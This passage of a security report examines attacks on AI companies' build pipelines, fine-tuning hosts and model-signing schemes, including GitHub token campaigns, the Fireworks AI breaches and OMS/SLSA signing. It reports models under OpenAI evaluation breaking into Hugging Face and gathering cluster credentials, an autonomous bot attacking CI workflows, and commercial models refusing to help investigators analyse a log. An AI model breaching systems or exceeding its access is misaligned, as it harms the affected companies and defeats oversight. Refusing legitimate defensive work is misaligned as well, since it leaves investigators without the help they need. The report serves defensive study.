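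The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and then some of the internal source code repositories that these employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware took a limited amount of credential material from the repositories and that no other information or code was affected. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on iOS, macOS and Windows, and the statement's Q&A adds Android. OpenAI therefore had to replace its macOS certificate for the second time in about five weeks.

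After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing stricter settings for installing packages, but the two employees' computers did not have them yet. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

In both cases OpenAI said it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, which presumably includes unreleased weights. It hired an outside forensics firm each time, but the published conclusions are its own. Neither statement describes a path from the affected systems to model storage. The Axios incident did expose a job that could sign OpenAI's software. If an attacker stole such a job's keys, a company that installs only programs it has signed would find it harder to keep altered software off the machines that hold its weights.

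### Stolen accounts that edit workflows

An attacker with a developer's account can edit the workflow directly, without poisoning a dependency. GitHub starts many workflows automatically when someone uploads a change, so write access to a repository is often enough to run code that can use the repository's secrets.

On September 2, 2025, someone used a maintainer's account to add a workflow to FastUUID, a small Python library. The workflow was named as a security check, but it only sent the project's PyPI token to an outside server. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked secrets, discovered it three days later and found the same pattern in other projects. The attackers had first read each project's legitimate workflows to learn which secrets those workflows used. GitGuardian named the campaign GhostAction and counted 327 affected users, 817 repositories and 3,325 stolen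 secrets.

LiteLLM depends on FastUUID, so the stolen token could have given the attackers a way into LiteLLM six months before TeamPCP found another way in. PyPI (2025) found no sign that the attackers had used the stolen tokens on its registry, and it invalidated all of them. But developers told GitGuardian that the attackers were already exploiting database credentials and keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. As far as GitGuardian reports, GhostAction took only secrets in 2025.

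A campaign called Megalodon altered far more repositories in May 2026. Xakep, a Russian computer security magazine, reports that attackers uploaded 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in six hours, under names that resembled those of ordinary build bots. One version of the malicious workflow ran at every code change. The other ran only when someone started it by hand, which made it less noticeable. We therefore can't tell from the number of altered repositories how many lost secrets.

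One confirmed victim was Tiledesk, an open-source platform for online chat. The attackers altered its GitHub repository without breaking into the account that publishes its packages, and the maintainer then unknowingly published infected versions. The malware collected secrets from build machines and searched source code for more, but Xakep does not report that it took model files.

The attackers in Megalodon may have obtained some of their accounts through infostealers, malware that collects passwords from infected computers. The security company Hudson Rock found that 331 of the 978 GitHub accounts involved, about a third, had appeared in infostealer logs. A company can therefore lose control of a build job if malware infects a developer's home computer.

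GhostAction returned in the summer of 2026 and grew sharply in October. The Colombian technology site ENTER.CO reports GitGuardian's finding that attackers used about 1,900 accounts to plant workflows in more than 30,000 repositories. The attacks peaked on October 8 and 9. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that another security company, Socket, found the malicious workflow even in repositories untouched for a decade. This suggests that the attackers went through every repository each account could access, without choosing targets. Two of the affected repositories were AI projects, pyllama and chatllama.

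The new version also searched each repository's entire history for credentials, including keys to the AI services of Anthropic and OpenAI. Deleting a key from the current code does not remove it from the history, and the key keeps working until its owner revokes it. Socket had seen no malicious packages from the campaign on PyPI or crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language. Both accounts describe a theft of secrets. ENTER.CO also mentions that Meta acknowledged the same week that someone had used a stolen credential to access its repositories, but does not link this to GhostAction.

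### wfx-loot and the problem of counting victims

The wfx-loot attack followed a month later. The security company Aikido named it after the attackers' own labels. The attackers began on November 10, 2026, by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Each contained only harmless notes and tested whether a stolen token gave them write access to the repository. If it did, they often inserted a script of about 1,500 lines that collected credentials.

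Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 probed repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. About one in six of the proposals went to a repository that the compromised account did not own but could write to as a collaborator. An outside contributor's stolen token could therefore make an organization a target.

TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports Aikido's finding that the script ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those probed. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.com, reports that the attackers altered 8,093 repositories from November 10 to 12. In 7,309 of these, they changed an existing workflow. In another 771, they added the script to the installation step of a package, so it could also run on the computer of a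 developer who installed that package.

The count of 8,093 altered repositories is the least certain figure. It covers only the main branches of public repositories, and iXBT.com does not make clear who counted them. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that a GitHub search returned more than 28,000 commits with one of the attackers' standard messages. Some repositories may have received several such commits, or more than 8,093 repositories may have been altered. By the time of that article, probes had risen to about 66,500 and confirmed thefts to about 1,970.

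| Campaign and date of the count | Probed | Altered | Confirmed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, September 2025 | No separate probes reported | 817 repositories | 3,325 secrets |
| Megalodon, May 2026 | No separate probes reported | 5,561 repositories | No total; Tiledesk confirmed as a victim |
| GhostAction, August and September 2026 | No separate probes reported | 772 repositories affected by October 5 | 26 secrets from 13 repositories |
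| GhostAction, October 2026 | No separate probes reported | More than 30,000 repositories | Unknown; attackers sought 3,174 secrets in the wave of October 8 and 9 |
| wfx-loot, November 10–12, 2026 | 61,764 repositories | 8,093 repositories | At least 1,835 repositories |
| wfx-loot, later in November 2026 | About 66,500 pull requests | No new count | About 1,970 cases |

Headlines tend to use the largest number available, which for wfx-loot is the number of probes. The smaller figures may be too low, because researchers outside GitHub can see only public repositories. The attackers also removed most of the evidence. Help Net Security reports that they undid their changes within a minute and deleted the job's logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the list of past runs. A company's repository may therefore look normal even if its secrets were recently stolen.

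GhostAction took only credentials, but Cybernews reports that the wfx-loot script also copied the project's source code, latest commits and recent workflow artifacts. In GitHub Actions, a workflow artifact is any file that a job saves for later use, such as a compiled program or a test report, so a job that produced an adapter could save it as one. None of these reports mentions model files among the stolen data, but of the campaigns described here, wfx-loot came closest to collecting them automatically. A 168 MB adapter would have been unusually large for a workflow artifact, but not extraordinary.

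### Changes that survive new secrets

A company that discovers such a theft normally replaces every secret the job could access. Replacing them was not enough after wfx-loot, because the script had also changed the settings that control who a cloud account trusts.

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions, such as the right to read certain files. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role and gain its permissions. Help Net Security reports that wfx-loot rewrites a role's trust policy to let any AWS account assume the role. The policy contains no password, so attackers can still assume the role from their own AWS account after the company replaces all its passwords and keys.

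The change in Azure uses the same OIDC standard as short-lived tokens. A company can configure an Azure application to accept signed identity statements from workflows in a particular GitHub repository, so it doesn't have to store a password there. This setting is called a federated identity credential, although it contains no secret. wfx-loot adds one for the repository it has compromised, and from then on a workflow in that repository can sign in to Azure as the application. Replacing all of the company's tokens doesn't stop this, because the login doesn't use any of them.

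The script also creates new, long-lived AWS keys, which the company may overlook if it replaces only the keys it knew about. To remove the attackers, an administrator has to find each added key and each altered trust setting in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

For a company that stores model artifacts in the cloud, these changes are more dangerous than the original theft. If one of the altered roles can read stored weights, the attackers can copy them directly from the cloud service months after the build job has ended. The reports on wfx-loot do not describe such a case.

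### Public and private repositories

GitHub has made stolen accounts harder to use in public repositories. Since July 28, 2026, it has held suspicious workflow runs there until a collaborator approves them, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). The hold stopped most of GhostAction's attempts in August and September. It was less successful against the large wave of October 8, in which Socket found that the malicious workflow had run in affected repositories. GitHub began blocking that workflow on October 9, and GitGuardian found that the waves of October 10 and 12 obtained no secrets. In November, wfx-loot's scripts ran in public repositories again. Most of them were in workflows that the projects already used, which may make them harder to distinguish from ordinary maintenance.

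The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. An AI company's unpublished training code is likely to be in one of these. In the Gheist campaign, attackers used tokens from the Trivy breach. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches (separate lines of work within a repository) that the attackers had planted from over 850 compromised accounts. In the public repositories Wiz examined, every run was still waiting for approval. In private repositories, the workflows ran and printed the repositories' secrets into their logs. The attackers downloaded the logs from GitHub and then deleted the runs.

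The attackers collected all the secrets through GitHub's normal interface, so blocking all outbound traffic except to GitHub would not have stopped them. Such a block also would not stop attackers from collecting a small model artifact that a hostile job had saved on GitHub, although the attackers did not do this in the cases Wiz describes.

They did take source code from some large organizations, copying private repositories and their history before planting their workflow. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from one of these organizations to list the contents of its AWS secrets store. Wiz does not say how the attackers obtained those credentials. Infosecurity Magazine reports that roughly two-thirds of the accounts involved were no longer available on GitHub by October 24, probably because of the response to Wiz's warning, but that the campaign was continuing.

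### Outside contributions and persistent runners

Open-source projects usually test changes proposed by strangers before deciding whether to accept them, which means running the strangers' code. This is fairly safe on a runner that is used for only one job and holds no secrets. It is much less safe on a persistent (reused) runner, where one job can leave behind a program that monitors the next.

The standard example is an attack on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that began at Meta and that many AI companies use to train their models. In January 2024, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan published an account of how they had gained control of some of the project's runners in 2023. At the time, GitHub by default required a maintainer's approval only for a person's first contribution. The researchers got a trivial correction accepted, and the project's workflows, some of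 which used persistent runners, then ran their later proposals without approval.

From there they obtained credentials belonging to later, trusted jobs, which would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases and put code on the machines of everyone who installed the altered version. They took secrets as proof and reported the weakness to Meta, but did not publish an altered release or steal model weights. The case matters for weights because PyTorch runs inside training programs, which have to load the models they train.

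PyTorch no longer has the weakness it had in 2023, and GitHub's hold on suspicious runs gives public projects a second defense against strangers. But attacks can now be automated. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an autonomous bot that attacked the CI workflows of major open-source projects for a week. Its targets included Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. The bot used five techniques, ran its own code in several of the projects and stole a token with write access to one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. Stawinski and Khan needed time and skill to study one project, but a bot can examine many at once, so small projects can no longer count on being overlooked.

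Attackers also still target persistent runners. On October 19, one version of the Gheist tool gained a job that searches companies' own runners for keys and tries to reach the host machine's files. Wiz called the job "buggy," but a working version would seriously threaten AI companies, whose own runners often handle models.

### Altered builds

The attacks described so far leave a trace in a repository, a tag or a registry, even if only for a minute. In 2020, however, intruders altered Orion, a program made by the US company SolarWinds, during the build itself. Many organizations use Orion to monitor their networks.

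The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems since 2019. They placed a program on a build machine. When compilation of Orion began, the program replaced one source file with a doctored copy, and it restored the original when the compiler had finished. The source code in the company's repository stayed clean throughout. SolarWinds signed the compiled software as usual and distributed it in updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The US government, which blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, later said the intruders had gone on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

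The intruders read emails and internal documents at some of these organizations, and Microsoft found that they had viewed some of its source code. No model weights are known to have been stolen, but weights were a far less valuable target in 2020 than they are today. The method would work well for stealing weights because the build machine needs no access to a model.

Largely in response to SolarWinds, the software industry developed standards for recording how a build takes place, including SLSA, which RAND's framework requires from SL4 upward. Many projects also now build on machines that exist for only one job, so an intruder cannot stay on them for months. But the attackers of 2026 rarely need to stay that long. They bypassed LiteLLM's build by uploading their own package, and they altered Tiledesk's source and let the maintainer build it. Similarly, in wfx-loot, automatic publishing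 jobs carried the script into a package on Packagist, the PHP package registry, before the attackers restored the source. Aikido thinks this was a side effect of a campaign to steal secrets, so the attackers may not have intended to alter published software.

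## Fine-tuning and model-hosting services

The attackers in the CI cases mostly took secrets, because ordinary build jobs hold little else of value. But nearly every job at a fine-tuning or hosting service reads a model, and the provider may run jobs for thousands of customers on the same equipment. In October 2026, intruders at one such provider, Fireworks AI, gained access to customers' datasets and some of their model files.

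### How a hosted fine-tuning job works

A customer first uploads a file of examples, often questions paired with the desired answers, to the provider's storage. Some customers instead keep the examples in their own cloud storage and give the provider a key. The customer then chooses a base model, the existing model that training starts from, and a few settings, such as the rank of the adapter and the number of passes through the examples. The provider's scheduling software finds a machine with free graphics processors and starts the job there in a container.

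The job loads the base model's weights into memory and converts the examples with the tokenizer. It processes the examples in small groups, compares the model's predictions with the desired answers and adjusts the adapter's weights to reduce the error. It periodically writes a checkpoint to storage. At the end it writes the adapter, or a full set of new weights if the customer chose to train all of them.

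An evaluation job often follows. It may send the new model's answers to another company's model for grading, which requires the customer's keys to outside services. Platforms usually pass these keys in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Other code in the same job can usually read these variables.

The provider then runs the finished model for the customer. Adapters make this cheap. For an input x, a layer that LoRA has changed computes

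W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

The matrix W is the same for every customer who uses that base model, so a server can keep one copy in memory and add each customer's small correction, or adapter, separately. If 100 customers have each tuned the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, separate copies would take up 14 TB, while one shared copy and 100 adapters of 168 MB each would take up about 157 GB. Providers therefore have a strong financial reason to keep many customers' adapters on one machine, and a program that gains control of that machine can read them all.

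### Whose code can reach whose files

The risk depends on what the service lets customers supply.

| What the customer supplies | Whose code runs | Files and secrets the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples as plain text | The provider's | The base model and that customer's examples |
| A dataset that can contain code | The provider's, and any code in the dataset | The dataset |
| Training or evaluation code | The provider's, the customer's and that of the customer's dependencies | The base model and that customer's examples, adapter and secrets |
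| A finished model to host | The provider's, and any code in the model file | That customer's model |

No job in the table needs another customer's files. Isolation between customers means that one customer's jobs, code and credentials cannot read or change another customer's files, whether by accident or deliberately. Cloud engineers also call this tenant isolation, because customers share the provider's machines.

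The job's container is one barrier, but containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape. Ami Luttwak of Wiz told TechTarget that containers are prone to misconfiguration and are "not a secure enough barrier between tenants." Wiz sells cloud security, but its researchers had by then broken out of containers at three providers.

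Isolating the machine that runs a job is not enough if the job has too many permissions. The cloud platform gives each job an identity, whose permissions determine which storage the job can open. Jobs also use internal services that all customers share, such as a container image registry, and each service has to check which customer a request comes from.

None of these barriers restricts the provider. Its staff and management software start jobs, move files and repair faults for all customers, so their credentials often give access to many customers' storage. An intruder with such a credential can reach that storage without running code in a customer's job or breaking out of a container.

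### Stealing a base model and stealing a tuned one

Theft of a private base model harms the developer that paid to train it. Any customer code that runs beside the weights could read them, so developers of closed models mostly accept examples rather than training code, and they keep the tuned weights on their own servers. They also can't safely give a customer the merged weights W′ = W + BA, where W is the base weights and BA is the adapter's update. A customer who also has the adapter can subtract BA from W′ to recover W, apart from rounding errors.

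The theft of a tuned model harms the customer who tuned it. This is the main danger on a service for open models, because anyone can already download the base model. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* describes the company's product as a platform to run and train open models, and Fireworks (2026) names Uber and Shopify among the companies that train and serve custom models on it.

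The training examples need as much protection as the adapter. A thief who has them and knows which base model was used can train a similar adapter, usually for a tiny fraction of what the base model cost. The examples may also contain personal data or trade secrets, which the thief can read directly.

A thief may also use a private model without copying it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. Anyone who found it could have sent questions to the models, though KrebsOnSecurity does not report that anyone copied the weights. A developer can stop such use by canceling the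 key.

Arize's *Fireworks AI*, a guide to connecting that fine-tuning service to Arize's testing software, explains that an API key is the only credential needed to run a customer's own fine-tuned models there. Whether a thief with that key could also download the models depends on the key's permissions.

### Excess permissions in Google Vertex AI

In November 2024, Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed two weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and hosting models. Both let someone with limited access to a customer's project, or workspace, reach much more of it.

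One weakness concerned custom jobs, in which Vertex AI runs the customer's own training code. These jobs ran under an identity that Google managed. Unit 42 found that this identity could read and write all the project's storage and read its database tables, although a training job normally needs only a small part of either. Like Hardy's compiler, a job therefore had permissions that its user could lack, so an employee who was allowed to start jobs but not to read the company's data could read it through a job.

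The other weakness exposed models directly. Unit 42's researchers deployed a model containing hidden code, as an employee might deploy a model downloaded from a public repository. When Vertex AI started the model, the code could use the hosting system's permissions to find and copy the project's other models, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

Google fixed both weaknesses. Unit 42 demonstrated them in its own environment and did not report reaching another customer's models, so the research is evidence of poor separation within one customer's project. If a company keeps experiments and finished products in the same project, one malicious download could still expose every model it has tuned. Unit 42 advised companies to keep test environments separate from production and to control who may deploy a model.

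### Shared components at Hugging Face

In its April 2024 research on Hugging Face, Wiz gained access to other customers' private models and data. Hugging Face offered a service that ran models uploaded by its users, including some in a file format that can contain executable code. Wiz uploaded a model in this format, and the model's code ran in a container on a shared cluster. From there, the code could obtain the identity of the underlying machine. Wiz gained its access through that identity, which had wider permissions in the cluster than any one customer's model needed.

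Wiz found another weakness in Spaces, where Hugging Face builds and runs small applications for its users. A customer's build could connect to an internal registry that also held other customers' container images. The registry's permissions were too broad, so the build could have replaced those images with altered ones. An intruder could have used this to put code into another customer's application, which made it the more serious fault in one respect.

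Wiz extended the work to Replicate and SAP over about a year. Its researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson told TechTarget that the team had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts" across the three providers, including models, datasets and code. This is Wiz's own estimate, and Wiz did not necessarily copy the files it could access. The providers have fixed the flaws. Wiz's advice for Hugging Face included blocking containers from requesting the identity of the machine they run on.

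### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Two years later, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face. The company processes datasets that users submit, and two features of its processing software could run code that a dataset contained or referred to. The intruders used these features to run code on one of the processing machines.

The intruders, which OpenAI (2026) identified as models it was evaluating, then took control of the machine itself. Hugging Face reports that they collected credentials for its cloud accounts and clusters and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It did not list private model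 weights among the files reached.

The Hugging Face case shows that a provider can end up running customers' code even if it accepts only data from them, so it has to check for this in every program that opens a submitted file. The machine that first opens a dataset is also a poor place to keep broad credentials, because it handles files from strangers.

Hugging Face closed both paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also tightened admission controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

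To investigate the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside its systems. A company that sends such logs to an outside AI service may be giving that service credentials that still work.

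### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice in October 2026, when the company had more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. The intruder used them to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, and obtained keys and tokens that customers had stored there. The credentials belonged to a Fireworks employee, according to Uber's notice, as reported by TechRadar, and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) by the security engineer Marc David.

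The second breach began with a security incident on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorized workload, which affected more customer data. Fireworks detected the activity the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that the attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

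Fireworks has not explained why its research and development machines gave access to customer data. Such machines commonly hold the extra, less secure copies that RAND warns about. Engineers often copy real data to them to reproduce a fault or test a new feature, and the main system's protections do not cover those copies.

Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and, in an update on November 9, attributed the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, known as LLMjacking. The buyers run models at the victim's expense. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google's finding that victims' charges had exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Such a group can profit from a customer's working key immediately but may find a specialized adapter hard to sell.

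Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that disclosed incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame one group. In the two thefts it traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes but did not use them heavily until four days later in one case and seven in the other. A customer who replaced its keys on the day of the theft would have avoided nearly all of the cost. Customers have less time to replace keys that open model storage, because a thief can copy an adapter in seconds.

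### Whether the intruders took model weights

Fireworks first announced that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It withdrew that assurance in its November update, writing in a passage quoted by TechRadar that it had also discovered "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The company has therefore confirmed that the breach affected model files, but "impact" could mean that the intruder copied them or only had access to them.

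The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. DoNews' *FireworksAI*, a Chinese news summary, describes the files as unfinished model weights, and UNN describes them as partly created models. On this reading, they could be checkpoints from training runs still in progress, and a checkpoint from late in a run may work almost as well as the finished model. But Fireworks could also have meant that the intruder got only parts of finished models. A thief can usually do little with a model that lacks half its layers.

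Accounts of the two breaches differ on what was compromised and in which incident. Cybernews reports that "model weights and datasets for certain customers" were compromised, without saying in which breach. Инк, a Russian business magazine, lists weights and datasets in its account of the October 24 breach, while UNN places the partly created models in the earlier breach. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights.

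These accounts would all be consistent if the first breach affected incomplete models and the second affected complete weights, which would make the second breach more serious for model theft. But the difference could also have arisen because a journalist shortened "incomplete model weights" to "model weights", and Fireworks' quoted statements don't settle which explanation is right.

Neither Fireworks nor the press reports name a customer whose model files the intruder reached, and Uber, Notion and Cursor have each described other kinds of data. The Fireworks case is still the clearest example in this report of criminals reaching customers' model files through a fine-tuning host. The datasets may have been the greater loss, because a thief with a customer's complete training set could rebuild that customer's adapter on a public base model.

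### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three Fireworks customers, Uber (ride-hailing), Notion (software for shared notes and documents) and Cursor (an AI programming tool), traced incidents of their own to Fireworks.

| Customer | What gave the intruder access | What the intruder reached | The customer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Fireworks' valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it | Drivers' personal data, including license details | Cut its data connections on October 9 |
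| Notion | Access to Fireworks' systems, where Notion had stored data | Transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI | Disconnected and deleted its files on November 3 |
| Cursor | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Records of coding agents' work, with working credentials in them | Told customers on October 30 and blocked the last known activity on November 1 |

In Uber's case, the intruder read the data on October 7, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it. Fireworks told Uber on October 9. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. The credentials were valid and belonged to a supplier whose access Uber expected, so the activity may have looked routine. Cybernews counts 7,870 affected drivers in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, the states for which it had figures. Инк later reported that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers.

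Notion took almost a week to learn which data had leaked, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. When Fireworks notified Notion on November 2, Notion's developers thought the incident involved only synthetic test data. On November 3, Notion deleted everything it stored with Fireworks, which could protect the data only from later intruders. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the files might include real customer records, and the final list was ready on November 8.

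The transcripts came from Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. They covered fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most contained nothing that linked them to a particular customer, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). But they included whatever users had typed, so a password pasted into a chat could have leaked.

The intruder got furthest in the Cursor incident. The key that Cursor had given Fireworks gave access to a store of coding agents' records, from which nobody had removed the credentials. The intruder used some of these to tamper with a copy of the extension for Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, and Cursor served the altered copy for about 11 hours on October 29. Data held for an AI supplier thus gave the intruder a way to send altered software to programmers' computers, some of which may have had access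 to their employers' source code and secrets.

David points out that none of the public statements confirm a single intrusion behind all three incidents. In all three, the customers had given Fireworks either data or the means to fetch it. Uber and Cursor could have limited the damage by making their credentials work only from Fireworks' network addresses and only for the files that a job needed. An intruder inside Fireworks might still have been able to fetch those files, but the address restriction would have blocked anyone using the stolen key from elsewhere.

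Customers can also leave fewer files on the service. Fireworks offers a zero data retention setting meant to keep the service from storing what customers send. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* reports that the setting is off by default and does not erase files uploaded earlier for batch jobs. Switching it on blocks uploads and batch jobs that require storage. Fine-tuning normally needs stored examples and produces a stored adapter, so customers can't rely on such a setting to protect these files. They have to delete the examples and old checkpoints themselves when the job is done.

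After the breaches, Fireworks replaced its credentials, removed unnecessary elevated privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without authorization, according to Cybernews. With fewer privileges, a stolen credential gives access to fewer accounts. The provider's systems must still be able to read a customer's adapter to run it, unless the customer encrypts the adapter and releases the key only to hardware whose running software has been verified.

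## What signatures and build records prove

A company that wants only verified software near its model weights usually checks the software's signature and build record. In 2026, attackers obtained genuine signatures and build records for their own malware. Malicious TanStack packages carried valid build records in May, and LiteLLM's release process signed a malicious version in October. The cryptography worked in both cases, but many users had assumed it proved more than it did.

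### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops shared security tools, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format lets recipients check that a model came from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since. OMS covers all of a model's files together, including the weights, tokenizer, configuration and, if the developer wishes, datasets.

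The signing program starts by computing a hash of every file, which is a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a 140 GB weights file or a configuration file of a few kilobytes. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

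The program then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. For a model with n files, the manifest M is

M = {(name₁, h₁), …, (nameₙ, hₙ)}, where hᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ)

Next, the program signs the manifest with a private key, which only the signer should hold:

s = Sign(private key, M)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating it requires the private key. One signature is enough for the whole model because it covers a manifest that lists each file's hash, and any change to a file would change its hash. OMS stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's files don't change and existing software can still load them.

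A public key is only a number, so the verifier also needs to know whose it is. OMS lets the developer choose how to establish this. A company can give its public key directly to the people who need it, or it can use a certificate, which is a signed statement linking a key to a name. The certificate can come from the company's own certificate authority or from Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

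Verification can take place months later on another machine. The verifier computes the hashes again and accepts the model only if all of the following are true:

- SHA-256(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every file in the manifest
- Verify(public key, M, s) succeeds
- the public key belongs to the signer that the verifier expected

Hashing a file requires reading every byte, which takes 70 seconds for the 140 GB model at an assumed 2 GB per second. An administrator may therefore prefer to check the model only once, when it arrives. But the check applies only to the bytes the program read at that moment. If someone could change the stored file afterwards, the platform has to check it again when it loads the weights.

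### A model with one changed file

Suppose a developer signs a model that consists of three files, and someone later replaces the tokenizer. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at verification | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41…e7 | 9c41…e7 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 27fa…03 | b86d…5a | No |
| Configuration | e015…9b | e015…9b | Yes |

If the tokenizer has changed, the verifier rejects the whole model, even though the weights, which make up nearly all of its bytes, are intact. This is correct because a different tokenizer can change how the model handles every sentence it receives.

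The intruder could try to hide the change by writing the new tokenizer's hash into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the developer's signature would no longer be valid for the manifest. The intruder could also sign the new manifest with another key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the check would fail only if the verifier required the signer to be the developer.

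Getting the developer's own system to sign the altered files is harder but more effective, because every comparison then succeeds. The attackers did this to LiteLLM's packages in October and did much the same to TanStack's build records in May.

### Short-lived certificates and the public log

A build job can leak a private signing key that a company keeps for years, which is why OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates after the Axios and TanStack attacks. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without keeping such a key.

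The training job creates a new key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with an OIDC token. The authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. After signing the manifest, the job can delete the private key so that it can't be stolen later.

The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, a public list in which others can detect any change to past entries. The short-lived certificate has usually expired by the time a customer downloads the model, so the developer publishes a proof of the log entry with the model. This proof gives the customer evidence that the job signed the model while the certificate was still valid.

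The certificate can identify a person or a workload, such as a particular workflow in a particular repository. A verifier can therefore require a signature from the release workflow and reject one from an employee's personal account.

According to Sigstore, the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing new models as if the company had signed them, but this is true only if someone monitors the log for the company's name. An insider who controls the release workflow can still get a certificate and sign a model. The entry is then public, so the company can discover it.

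If a company records the signature of an unreleased model in the public log, outsiders could learn when it signs models and which workflow it uses. The entry contains hashes and the signer's identity, which do not reveal the weights. OMS also works with a private copy of Sigstore, although fewer people then watch the log.

### Provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance records how a file was made, which a signature on the finished file does not. It typically includes the exact commit and the settings, and a user can compare each entry with what the project normally uses.

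The value of a build record depends on who could have falsified it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the scheme that RAND's framework refers to, grades builders on that basis. Its current build track has four levels, including level 0 for builds that meet no requirements.

| Level | What the builder has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nobody can tell how the package came about |
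| Build L1 | Produce provenance | Anyone who handles the record can forge it |
| Build L2 | Run on a hosted platform that produces signed provenance | Code inside a build may reach the signing identity or affect other builds |
| Build L3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets away from them | The platform may faithfully build harmful source code or follow harmful instructions |

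SLSA (2026) describes L2 as a guarantee against impostor packages. An attacker can publish a package under a name that a company's build is likely to request, but cannot produce provenance from the legitimate project's repository. A build that requires this provenance will refuse the package.

L3 has three requirements that matter for the TanStack case. A build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache (files kept from earlier runs to save time) that another build uses. It must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. And it must not leave anything behind that influences the next build.

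According to SLSA, users at L2 have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, because code in the build environment may be able to misuse the signing identity. At L3, they have to trust the platform instead. GitHub's current route to L3 requires developers to call a shared workflow that they don't write, so users depend on whoever controls that workflow.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, so a package that relies on it alone falls short of RAND's recommendations for SL4 and above.

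### Unchanged, built by the right system, approved

People often treat "signed" as a single property, but it can refer to three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How it can be true of a harmful file |
|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unchanged | Hashes and a signature | Someone altered the file before the system signed it |
| A named builder made them | Provenance | Hostile code ran inside that builder |
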